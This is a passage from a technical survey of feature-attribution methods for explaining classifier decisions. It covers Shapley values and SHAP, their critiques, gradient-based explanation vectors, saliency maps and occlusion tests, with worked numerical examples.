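Additivity is harder to justify. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that game theorists have called it mathematically convenient and less innocuous than the other axioms. Without it, however, every feature with any influence could get the same amount, even in a linear model. Kumar and colleagues also show that the Shapley value can be nearly as uninformative for models that multiply features together. If f(x) is the product of independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output,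 whatever its value. With x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 10 and each feature gets 5. This split is fair in that the expected output is zero until both values are known, but it does not show that one value is a thousand times the other.

### Sampling instead of counting subsets

In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja had computed Δ(S) by training the classifier again on only the features in S and reclassifying the instance. This needs the training data and the learning algorithm, so it doesn't work on a black box, and it means training a new classifier for every subset. The definition of 2010 uses one classifier and only its outputs. It still involves every subset and every combination of replacement values, however, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the shares by sampling. To estimate the share of feature i, their algorithm repeats four steps:

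1. Choose a random order of the features and a random instance y.
2. Build a mixed instance that has x's values for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and y's values for the rest.
3. Build another that is the same except that feature i also has its value from y.
4. Subtract the classifier's output for the second mixture from its output for the first.

Suppose the order is debts, income, years in job, and we want the Shapley value of income. Both mixtures have the applicant's debts and a random person's years in the job, and differ only in income. The average difference between their predictions, over many random orders and people, approaches the Shapley value. The method doesn't need to list subsets of features, and it handles continuous features without difficulty.

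The number of samples m for a given accuracy follows from the usual formula for the error of an average:

$$m=\frac{Z^2\sigma^2}{e^2}$$

where e is the largest acceptable error, Z depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%) and σ² is the variance of the differences. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. In this worst case, keeping the error under 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. The largest variance that Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured for any feature value was 0.44, which brings the number below 30,000.

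They tested the algorithm on eight classifiers, including a neural network, a random forest and boosted decision trees, and on 23 data sets. Eight of the data sets were artificial and small enough to compute the exact shares. On those, a thousand samples per feature gave fairly low errors, and with more than 10,000 the estimates were very close for every feature and test instance. On a laptop of the time, explanations for the smaller data sets appeared almost instantly, and most of the others took less than a minute. The method was too slow on a set of heart rhythm records with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes classifier took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concede that the method is less suitable for data with several hundred features, but add that an explanation with so many features would be hard for anyone to read anyway.

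The explanations also reflected the classifiers' mistakes. When a neural network had overfitted purely random data, the explanation showed the pattern it had wrongly learned. A decision tree and a random forest both classified one animal as a bird, but the decision tree's explanation consisted only of the animal's feathers, while the random forest's also included its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair.

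In the most practical example, a random forest predicted that cancer would probably not recur in a breast cancer patient from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana. The low number of affected lymph nodes contributed most to this prediction, and the absence of invasion into vessels and tissue also supported it. The only large contribution against it came from the high proportion of removed lymph nodes that were affected. Štrumbelj and Kononenko report that oncologists found this kind of explanation very useful, but the paper gives no measurement to support this.

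Long texts require much more computation than the heart records did. If each word of a 1,000-word document counts as a feature, the worst-case bound is 65 million samples, each of which runs the classifier twice. One remedy is to treat groups of inputs as single players. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, illustrates this with an image of 65,536 pixels divided into four blocks, which have only 16 subsets. But the explanation then cannot distinguish between pixels in the same block. Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021), in *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, instead ignore large subsets, or consider only groups of related features. They report large savings in time with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With 20 features and groups of at most three, 1,350 subsets remain out of about a million, but the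 method would miss an effect that requires four features at once.

### SHAP and its uniqueness theorem

Shapley values became widespread through SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced together with a software package. By October 2025, van Batenburg counted more than 29,000 citations of their paper. They observed that several explanation methods, although derived in different ways, all produce a simple model of the same form:

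$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee call these additive feature attribution methods. They count six, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, the local surrogate LIME, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences back through a neural network.

They then require three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals f(x) when all features are present. Missingness means that a feature missing from the instance gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if feature i adds at least as much to every subset in one model as it does in another, its attribution in the first model must not be lower. They prove that only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any other additive method must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency. This gave users a reason to prefer Shapley values without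 having to judge the formula itself.

The theorem is false as stated. It rests on a 1985 result by Peyton Young that also assumes symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee believed followed from the other properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample. Let f be x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is nearly always 0 but all three are 1 in this instance. Suppose a method adds the features in a fixed order and credits each with the change it makes when added. The last feature gets almost all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature about 1/3. The fixed-order method satisfies local accuracy because the changes sum to the total. It satisfies consistency because a feature that adds at least as much to every subset also adds at least as much to the one subset that precedes it in the order. Van Batenburg proves that the theorem holds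 once symmetry is assumed. This repair matters little in practice, since few people would defend an explanation that depends on the order of the features.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people agree with the Shapley division. They told participants that a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for one with both and 0 for one with neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The Shapley value gives 1 to each. In another story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $1 for each correct answer by the best scorer. The Shapley values divide this $5 into $3, $2 and $0. People's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT. However, the published comparison uses only the most common answer among 30 people in one story and 52 in the other. In both stories, people also had to divide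 up credit, which is the problem the Shapley value was invented for, so the results do not show that a refused applicant wants her refusal divided up in this way.

Kernel SHAP estimates the values by weighted regression. In 2018, Lundberg, Erion and Lee published TreeSHAP, a fast method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. A tree has only one output per leaf, so TreeSHAP can compute the expected output for a subset of features from the share of training examples that reach each leaf, without random sampling.

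### What takes the place of an absent feature

The axioms divide up the worth v(S) of the subsets but do not determine what that worth is. For a classifier, it depends on what replaces the features outside S. SHAP's authors define it as a conditional expectation, in which the replacement values come from cases that share the known values. The alternative is a marginal expectation, in which they come from all cases:

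$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Marginal and conditional expectations are equal when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee assumed independence to make the computation feasible, so their software for arbitrary models estimated marginal expectations instead of the conditional ones in their theory.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-feature example that fits the bank with incomes in both dollars and euros. Let 1 stand for a high income and 0 for a low one, with half the customers in each group, and let the classifier simply output the dollar record. For a customer with a high income, the expected outputs are:

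| Known | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dollars | 1 | 1 |
| Euros | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of dollars | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of euros | 1/4 | 0 |

With conditional expectations, the euros get half of the credit even though the classifier doesn't use them. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input we should set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. This gives the marginal expectation, however the features affect one another among real customers. They therefore regard Lundberg and Lee's approximation as the correct quantity, and warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

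Their experiments support this less than their reasoning does. They compared both versions on linear models, where they took the true contribution of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean. This is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the marginal version was certain to do better, apart from sampling error.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with conditional expectations in a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten measurements. The other seven still received non-zero attributions. They also showed that the attributions become unstable when the expectations are conditioned directly on the training data. If every value of an instance is unique in the data, learning any one of them identifies the instance and fixes the expected output. The first feature in the order then gets all the credit, so averaged over all orders, every feature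 gets the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical.

There is, however, a serious case for the conditional version. A bank's model may never read ethnicity but use postcodes as a proxy for it. Marginal Shapley values then give ethnicity zero, whereas conditional ones can reveal its indirect influence. Marginal expectations also bring back the problem of impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on such inputs, which made the explanations look harmless.

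Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the conditional version also depends on which features someone decides to list. In the "1 OR 1" example, the two features get 1/8 each. If an exact copy of the second feature is added, the conditional Shapley values become 1/12 each. The first feature loses a third of its credit, while the second feature and its copy together rise to 1/6, although the classifier gives the same answer in every case that can occur. Two auditors of the same model could therefore report different degrees of influence for a protected characteristic only because one of them counted its copy as a separate feature.

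Other proposals choose the comparison more deliberately. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which gives absent features their values from a single reference instance. They prove that it is the only method with a longer list of properties, which concern the classifier itself as well as v. For a refused applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares the characteristics she cannot change, so that none of the refusal is attributed to her age. The reference must still be chosen, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of all zeros can be misleading because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers interventions in the real world as well as on the program's inputs. If raising someone's education would also raise her income, education gets credit for both effects, but the calculation requires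 knowledge of such causal relationships.

Researchers have not settled on how to replace the values of absent features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) still lists random, conditional and causal replacements as common choices. An engineer who wants to know what the program does with its inputs has good reason to use marginal values, provided the program's outputs on unlikely combinations of inputs are sensible. Someone looking for hidden proxies for ethnicity needs conditional or causal values.

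### Features that matter but score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that Shapley values can mislead about which features are relevant to a decision, even when all features are independent. They start from sufficient explanations, the smallest sets of feature values that fix the decision whatever the other features are. They call a feature relevant if at least one sufficient explanation contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, and an irrelevant one can have a non-zero value, even in the same instance. An irrelevant feature can also rank above a relevant one.

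One of their examples can naturally be read as a lending rule. The bank judges existing customers only by their payment record and new customers only by their salary. It refuses an existing customer with a poor record and a high salary. Her salary is irrelevant because her status and record determine the decision. If all eight combinations of status, record and salary are equally common, the Shapley values for approval are −1/4 for her status, −3/8 for her record and +1/8 for her salary. The salary gets credit because someone who didn't yet know that she was an existing customer would think approval more likely after learning that her salary was high.

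In this case the irrelevant feature at least ranks last. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a smaller example with a worse result, for a model that outputs a number:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

For the instance (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of x₂. The average output is 3/4. It becomes 1 if we know only x₁ and 5/4 if we know only x₂. Learning x₁ therefore adds 1/4 when it comes first and subtracts 1/4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The value for x₂ is the average of 1/2 and 0, or 1/4. A user who ranked the features by these values would try to change x₂, but changing x₂ alone cannot alter the output.

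Such cases are not limited to models with numerical outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are boolean functions whose Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on models small enough to compute them, and the two feature rankings almost never matched. More samples could in principle reduce this approximation error, but even exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

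The seriousness of the relevance problem depends on what a user takes the numbers to mean. None of Shapley's axioms requires that irrelevant features get zero. The dummy axiom covers only features that never change the worth of any subset, so it does not cover the salary, which matters for new customers. The shares in both examples correctly describe how the known values move the expected output away from its average. They do not correctly show which values settled this decision, which is probably what the refused applicant wants to know.

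In work such as *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the characteristic function. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the values in S are enough to determine the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it always gets zero, while every relevant feature gets a positive share. In the lending example, status and payment record now get 1/2 each and salary gets 0. In the example with two features, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In "1 OR 1", each value still gets 1/2.

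The correction has its own drawbacks. Because every share is zero or positive, the scores no longer show whether a value counted for or against the applicant. A set of values that determines the decision in 999 cases out of 1,000 is treated the same as one that determines nothing, even if the one exception is a combination that never occurs in reality. Checking sufficiency can also be very slow. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that, even for some restricted kinds of classifier, no fast exact algorithm for scores that respect relevance is likely to exist. The prototype nuSHAP therefore works from samples of the model's behaviour. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares its rankings with those of SHAP on 50 randomly chosen instances from each data set and finds essentially no correlation between them. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to be confined to specially constructed examples, though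 the comparison cannot show which ranking is better.

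## Explaining a decision by the local gradient

Estimating Shapley values takes thousands of runs of the classifier and requires choosing what replaces an absent feature. Baehrens and colleagues ask the narrower question of how the class probability changes when the instance moves a very short distance. If the probability is a smooth function of the features, they can find the answer by calculating its gradient once, without removing any features.

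### The explanation vector

For a classifier with two classes, let p(x) be the probability of the positive class. The explanation vector of an instance x₀ is the gradient of p at that point:

$$\eta(x_0)=\nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}=\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d}\right)\Bigg|_{x=x_0}$$

The gradient has one entry per feature. A small increase in a feature raises p if its entry is positive and lowers p if its entry is negative, and the size of the entry is the rate of change. The gradient points in the direction in which p rises fastest.

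Suppose the bank that computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ from income and debt (in tens of thousands of dollars) turns it into a probability of repayment with the logistic function, so that a score of 6 means even odds:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x_1-3x_2-6)}},\qquad \nabla p(x)=p(x)\,(1-p(x))\,(2,\,-3)$$

For the applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000, p is 0.27 and the explanation vector is (0.39, −0.59). Based on this vector, $1,000 more income would raise p by about 0.039, and $1,000 less debt would raise it by about 0.059. The exact changes are 0.041 and 0.063.

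Another applicant has the same debts but earns $70,000. Her p is 0.993 and her vector is (0.013, −0.020), about thirty times shorter. Her income is the main thing in her favour, yet its entry is almost zero because a little more or less income hardly affects a prediction that is nearly certain. This is called saturation. The entry measures how much a small change in a feature would change the prediction, which can be very different from how much the feature contributed to the prediction.

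The sizes of the entries also depend on the units. For the first applicant, debt has the larger entry. But if the standard deviation among customers is $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt, and the bank measures both in standard deviations, her vector becomes (0.79, −0.59) and income has the larger entry. Baehrens and colleagues rescaled the features this way in two of their three experiments. This is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on how much other people's incomes vary.

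For more than two classes, the explanation is the gradient of the probability that the input belongs to any class other than the one assigned. A positive entry then means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely, so for an accepted applicant the signs are the reverse of those above.

Baehrens and colleagues see an advantage over leaving out features, because the instance can move in any direction, changing several features at once. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the rate of change in any direction is a weighted sum of the separate entries, and each entry still comes from varying one feature alone. If the output is x₁x₂ and both features are zero, both entries are zero, although raising the two features together would raise the output. The gradient can also miss reasons that are redundant with each other, as the leave-one-out method can.

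### Sensitivity analysis before explanation vectors

Researchers had studied the sensitivity of neural networks to their inputs for two decades. Casimir Klimasauskas presented sensitivity analysis to programmers as a way to explain a network's decisions in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 article in the magazine issue *FRONTIERS OF BIOCOMPUTING*. The patent *Neural network having expert system functionality* describes the technique with a medical example of changing one symptom and running the network again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

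Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, includes a paper with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete that uses exact derivatives. For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the sensitivity of output k to input i:

$$\frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i}=o_k'\sum_j w_{kj}\,y_j'\,v_{ji}$$

Here v and w are the weights of the hidden and output layers, and y′ and o′ are the slopes of the neurons' activation functions. The weights are fixed after training, but the slopes depend on the input, so each instance has its own sensitivities.

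These sensitivities are in effect local explanations, but Zurada and his co-authors wanted to find inputs the network could do without, so they combined the values over the whole training set. They averaged squares or absolute values, because positive and negative sensitivities would otherwise cancel. Alternatively, they took the maximum, to avoid discarding an input that matters in only a few cases. In one test, the outputs depended on three of four inputs. From the averages, they correctly identified the fourth as unnecessary, and a network trained without it was just as accurate. When they deleted an input that mattered, the error stayed at about 0.25, far above the target of 0.001.

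*Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) defines the saliency of an input as the rise in a network's training error when that input is removed. It uses derivatives only to approximate this rise without retraining the network tens of thousands of times. The network in the paper used 64 brain scans to estimate how fast people were moving their eyes, and its map highlighted the visual cortex. The map describes the whole model, and computing it requires the right answers because it measures errors, whereas an explanation vector requires only the classifier's output for one instance. "Saliency map" later came to mean something closer to an explanation vector, the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of one image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this gradient for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

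### Classifiers that return only labels

A classifier that returns only labels has no useful gradient. Its output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes. Some of these classifiers compute a number before they choose a label. A support vector machine, for example, chooses the class by the sign of a score

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)+b$$

where the kernel k measures how similar x is to the training example xᵢ. It is tempting to differentiate this score, but with the common radial kernel the similarity fades to zero with distance. Far from the data the score therefore returns to a constant, even where the class is not in doubt.

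For example, a classifier might have one feature and two training examples, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1, with weights of −1 and +1, b = 0 and the kernel e^{−(x−xᵢ)²}. The score is 0.37 at x = 2 and 0.02 at x = 3, where its derivative is −0.07. The derivative suggests that moving right makes the positive class less likely, even though the point would also move further from the negative example. Engineers often convert such scores into probabilities with an S-shaped curve, as John Platt proposed in 1999. This would not correct the direction of the gradient, because the probability rises with the score.

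Baehrens and colleagues instead imitate the classifier g with one that has a probability function, the Parzen window classifier:

1. Let g label the training points. It can also label as many new points as one likes.
2. Centre a bell-shaped curve of width σ on every point. At any x, the estimated probability of a class is the share of the total height that comes from points with that label.
3. Choose the width at which the imitation's labels disagree with those of g least often.
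4. Differentiate the imitation's probability.

In the example with two points, curves of the same shape as the kernel give the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^{−4x}), which increases with x everywhere, as it should.

Their formula for the resulting vector takes up two lines, but it can be rearranged into

$$\hat\zeta(x)=\frac{q\,(1-q)}{\sigma^2}\,\bigl(m_{\text{other}}-m_{\text{same}}\bigr)$$

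where q is the estimated probability that x belongs to another class than the one g assigned. The two m's are the average positions of the points labelled with other classes and of the points labelled with the assigned class, both weighted by the height of their curves at x. The vector therefore points from nearby cases with the same label towards nearby cases with a different one. Suppose q is 0.2 for a refused applicant, and that the accepted customers around her earn $10,000 more and owe $5,000 less, on average, than the refused ones. With a width of $10,000, her vector is 0.16 × (1, −0.5), or (0.16, −0.08).

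The formula uses only the labels g assigns, so two classifiers that agree on all labels receive exactly the same explanation, as Baehrens and colleagues point out. If their labels differ, the explanations differ too, as they should. But classifiers can agree for different reasons. Suppose again that the bank records every income in both dollars and euros, and the classifier uses only the dollars. Accepted and refused customers differ in both columns, so after rescaling, both columns get the same entry in the explanation. Labelling artificial customers whose dollar and euro incomes vary independently would reveal the difference, but it would mean applying g to people who cannot exist. The LIME paper later used the Parzen method for comparison in its experiments.

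### Irises and handwritten digits

The first experiment used a data set of 150 iris flowers from three species, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a flower by a vote of the four most similar training examples, to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. It misclassified 4 of 50 test flowers. The best Parzen imitation, with a width of 0.26, had an error of 3%.

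*Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica* were in the same class here, but their explanation vectors pointed in opposite directions. A setosa would need larger petals to be classified as a versicolor, and a virginica would need smaller ones. Averaged over the class, these vectors would partly cancel, and the size of the entries alone would not show that the two species received the same label for different reasons.

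The second experiment used 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights, so each image had 256 features. A support vector machine trained on 47 twos and 53 eights misclassified 5 of 100 test images. The Parzen imitation assigned a different class from the support vector machine to 2 of the 100.

An explanation vector with 256 entries can be displayed as an image. For several twos, this image showed the strokes that were missing for an eight. Baehrens and colleagues also added the vector to a digit in equal steps and displayed the results, and some twos gradually turned into eights. Eights were harder to turn into twos, probably because many lay deep among other eights. The vectors were less distinct on the test images. One supposed two was really a dash included in the data by mistake, and its vector sensibly showed which parts to add and which to remove.

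These pictures show clearly what a gradient means, but they are weak evidence that the method explains this particular support vector machine. The machine made no errors on its 100 training images, so the labels it supplied for the imitation were the correct ones. At the same width, any other classifier that made no errors on those images would have received the same vector for every test image that both classifiers labelled alike. The missing strokes are roughly the difference between the average nearby eight and the average nearby two, and that difference would look plausible whatever the machine had learned.

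### Peaks, plateaus and the width of the window

A gradient can be zero where a feature matters most. Suppose a classifier uses body temperature and height to predict whether a patient is ill, and the probability of "ill" is 1 − e^{−(t−37)²}, where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius. For a patient at exactly 37 degrees, both entries of the explanation vector are zero, so the vector does not distinguish temperature, which alone determines the prediction, from height, which never affects it.

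In this case, Baehrens and colleagues propose using second derivatives. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives, and its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which the probability of another class curves upwards most. For the patient, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

so the direction is that of temperature. It has no sign, because a rise and a fall both lead towards "ill". The remedy works at the top of a peak, but it requires many more numbers. For a digit of 256 pixels, the Hessian has 65,536 entries, about half of them duplicates.

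On a plateau, where the probability is flat all around the instance, the second derivatives are zero too. Baehrens and colleagues then suggest widening the Parzen window to include points from beyond the boundary. They tried three widths on a support vector machine with two features. The width that best fitted the machine's labels gave vectors at points along the boundary and zeros inside each class. A larger width also gave useful vectors inside each class, pointing towards the other class. An even larger width left only two directions, and some vectors pointed the wrong way.

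The wider window has a cost. In the third step of their procedure, they choose the width by agreement with the classifier, but here they recommend a width that agrees less well because its explanations are more useful. Agreement on labels can also leave the size of the vector undetermined. With one negative point at −1 and one positive point at +1, the imitation puts the boundary at zero whatever the width, so all widths give identical labels. The gradient at the positive point nevertheless varies greatly:

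| Width σ | Probability of the positive class at x = 1 | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

A classifier that returns only labels has no true slope against which to check these values. The direction of the vector can still be informative, but its length depends partly on the choice of window.

Gradient explanations are also sensitive to outliers. One mislabelled point can bend the probability function, which affects the gradient more than the prediction. Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients over a small box around the instance.

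### Toxic and detoxifying substructures

The mutagenicity study provides the best evidence for explanation vectors. Its classifier had its own probability function, so the study did not need a second model to imitate it. The data were results for 6,512 compounds from the Ames test, a standard laboratory test of whether a chemical causes mutations. A program described each compound by counting 142 kinds of molecular substructure. Baehrens and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512.

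They used a Gaussian process classifier, which estimates both a score f̄(x) and the variance v(x) that expresses its uncertainty about that score. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density, then

$$p=\Phi(z),\quad z=\frac{\bar f}{\sqrt{1+v}},\qquad \nabla p=\varphi(z)\left(\frac{\nabla \bar f}{\sqrt{1+v}}-\frac{\bar f\,\nabla v}{2(1+v)^{3/2}}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is the effect of a changing score, and the second is the effect of changing uncertainty. Far from the training data, the classifier's probability returns to 0.5. If a compound at the edge of the data is classified as harmless, its vector may therefore point away from all known compounds. Baehrens and colleagues reply that such vectors are too short to affect the search for influential features. That holds when someone compares entries across compounds, but a chemist who looks at one unusual compound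 will still get a ranking of its features, even if every entry is tiny.

The ten known toxic substructures all had mostly positive gradients, except the rare aromatic nitrosamine. Five other substructures, known to make toxic ones harmless, all had mostly negative gradients. Their average rank among the 142 features was 138, close to the maximum possible average of 140. Ten further random splits of the data confirmed the results. The classifier was not given information about which substructures were toxic, so Baehrens and colleagues argue that chemists could have discovered this from the vectors.

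The epoxides in steroids were an exception, as toxicologists already knew. Baehrens and colleagues compared the epoxide gradients of steroids with those of other compounds, and a test for a difference between the two distributions gave a p-value of 0.00 to two decimals. For a random group of compounds, the p-value was 0.12. Aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxic group, showed a similar but less clear pattern (0.00 for steroids and 0.16 for a random group). Baehrens and colleagues suggest that steroids may be partly immune to it too, which they had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

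This second finding is only a hypothesis. Steroids share a backbone of four rings, so they lie close together in the feature space, and their gradients would probably be similar for many features. A gradient near zero can also mean saturation rather than immunity. Laboratory evidence supports the immunity interpretation for epoxides, but checking it for nitrosamines would require testing the compounds.

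Researchers still often evaluate explanations against chemists' lists of toxic substructures. Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting neural network models for toxicity prediction by extracting learned chemical features*, use the alerts of the expert system Derek Nexus as ground truth for explanations of neural networks. Such lists test the classifier and the explanation together, as do the artificial problems of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko.

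### Derivatives of counts and categories

Baehrens and colleagues designed their method for continuous features, but the features in the mutagenicity study are counts. A molecule can contain no epoxide or one, but not 0.01 of one. The classifier's smooth function is also defined between these counts, and the derivative is its slope at a single point.

Raising a count by one can be a large step in standard deviations. Suppose 5% of compounds contain one epoxide and the rest contain none. The standard deviation is then about 0.22, so adding an epoxide moves a compound by 4.6 standard deviations. If the epoxide's entry in the gradient is 0.1, a linear extrapolation predicts that the probability of mutation rises by 0.46. A Gaussian process's function is curved, so its prediction may change by a quite different amount. It would be safer to compute the prediction with and without the epoxide and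 subtract, though a real change to a molecule often alters several counts at once.

The gradient also has entries for substructures that a compound does not contain. Baehrens and colleagues include all 4,512 test compounds in each feature's distribution, whether or not they have the substructure. This suits a chemist who is deciding how to modify a promising drug and wants to know which additions would be dangerous. But someone who asks why the classifier labels a compound toxic is asking about the groups that the compound contains.

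*Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models* (Webb, Hanser and colleagues, 2014) uses combinations of features instead of derivatives. It describes each molecule by features that are either present or absent, and runs the classifier on combinations of the present ones. A molecule with four present features has 15 combinations. Removing one feature at a time would miss redundant reasons, such as two toxic groups in the same molecule. The number of combinations roughly doubles with each additional feature, so the method limits their size or cuts the molecule into connected fragments.

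Derivatives are less suited to categories without an order. If a bank codes clerks as 1, nurses as 2 and drivers as 3, the derivative for a nurse describes a small step towards being a driver, and renumbering the occupations would change it. Giving each occupation its own column of zeros and ones removes the arbitrary order, but the derivative then describes an applicant who is slightly more of a nurse while remaining fully a clerk. The derivative has no clear meaning for such features, unlike the change in output when one category replaces another.

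## Saliency maps for image networks

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels gives a classifier 150,528 input values. That is too many numbers to read as a list, but people can view them as an image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore displayed the gradient of a class score as an image, called a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most.

### The gradient of a class score

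Their classifier was a deep convolutional network, in which the early layers slide small filters across the image and later layers combine the filters' responses. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, to distinguish 1,000 classes. The last layer computes a score $S_c$ for each class c, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

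$$P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

One pass backwards through the network gives the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to every input value. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map shows the largest in absolute value:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

where $I_{ijk}$ is the intensity of channel k in row i and column j. A pixel with derivatives of −0.3 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.2 for blue gets a value of 0.3.

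Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique. Both methods differentiate the classifier at the instance, so both describe only small changes. But an explanation vector is the gradient of a probability, and a saliency map uses the score, which can give a different answer. The two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}=P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}-\sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

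Suppose a network knows only cats and dogs and gives a photograph a 0.6 probability of showing a cat. If brightening one pixel raises both scores at a rate of 3, the pixel is salient for "cat" although it has no effect on the probability. If brightening another pixel leaves the cat score alone and lowers the dog score at a rate of 2, the pixel is not salient, yet it raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.48. Simonyan and colleagues preferred scores to probabilities because of a related experiment, in which they generated artificial images typical of a class. When they searched for images with a high probability, the images were less clear, since the probability can be raised by lowering the scores of the other classes.

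The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a saliency map does not show whether a pixel that is bright in the map should become lighter or darker in the image. Baehrens and colleagues kept the direction and could show which strokes a handwritten two lacked to be an eight.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. They did this for each of the network's five most probable classes. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner, it had learned only from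 class labels, not from object locations. It still did better than the group's 2012 entry, which had used object locations and failed on 50.0%.

This is good evidence that the gradient carries information about an object's position, but weaker evidence that the maps explain the network's decisions. The colour segmentation contributed to the result, and if a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a map that explains its decisions should highlight the water rather than the boat.

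### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their network classified photographs using the object itself or its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the network at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The drop in probability is the leave-one-out difference from the earlier sections, with a patch of pixels as the feature and grey as the baseline.

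In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer came from lettering on the car, but the output depended most on a wheel. A strong response to part of an image therefore does not show that the part matters to the decision.

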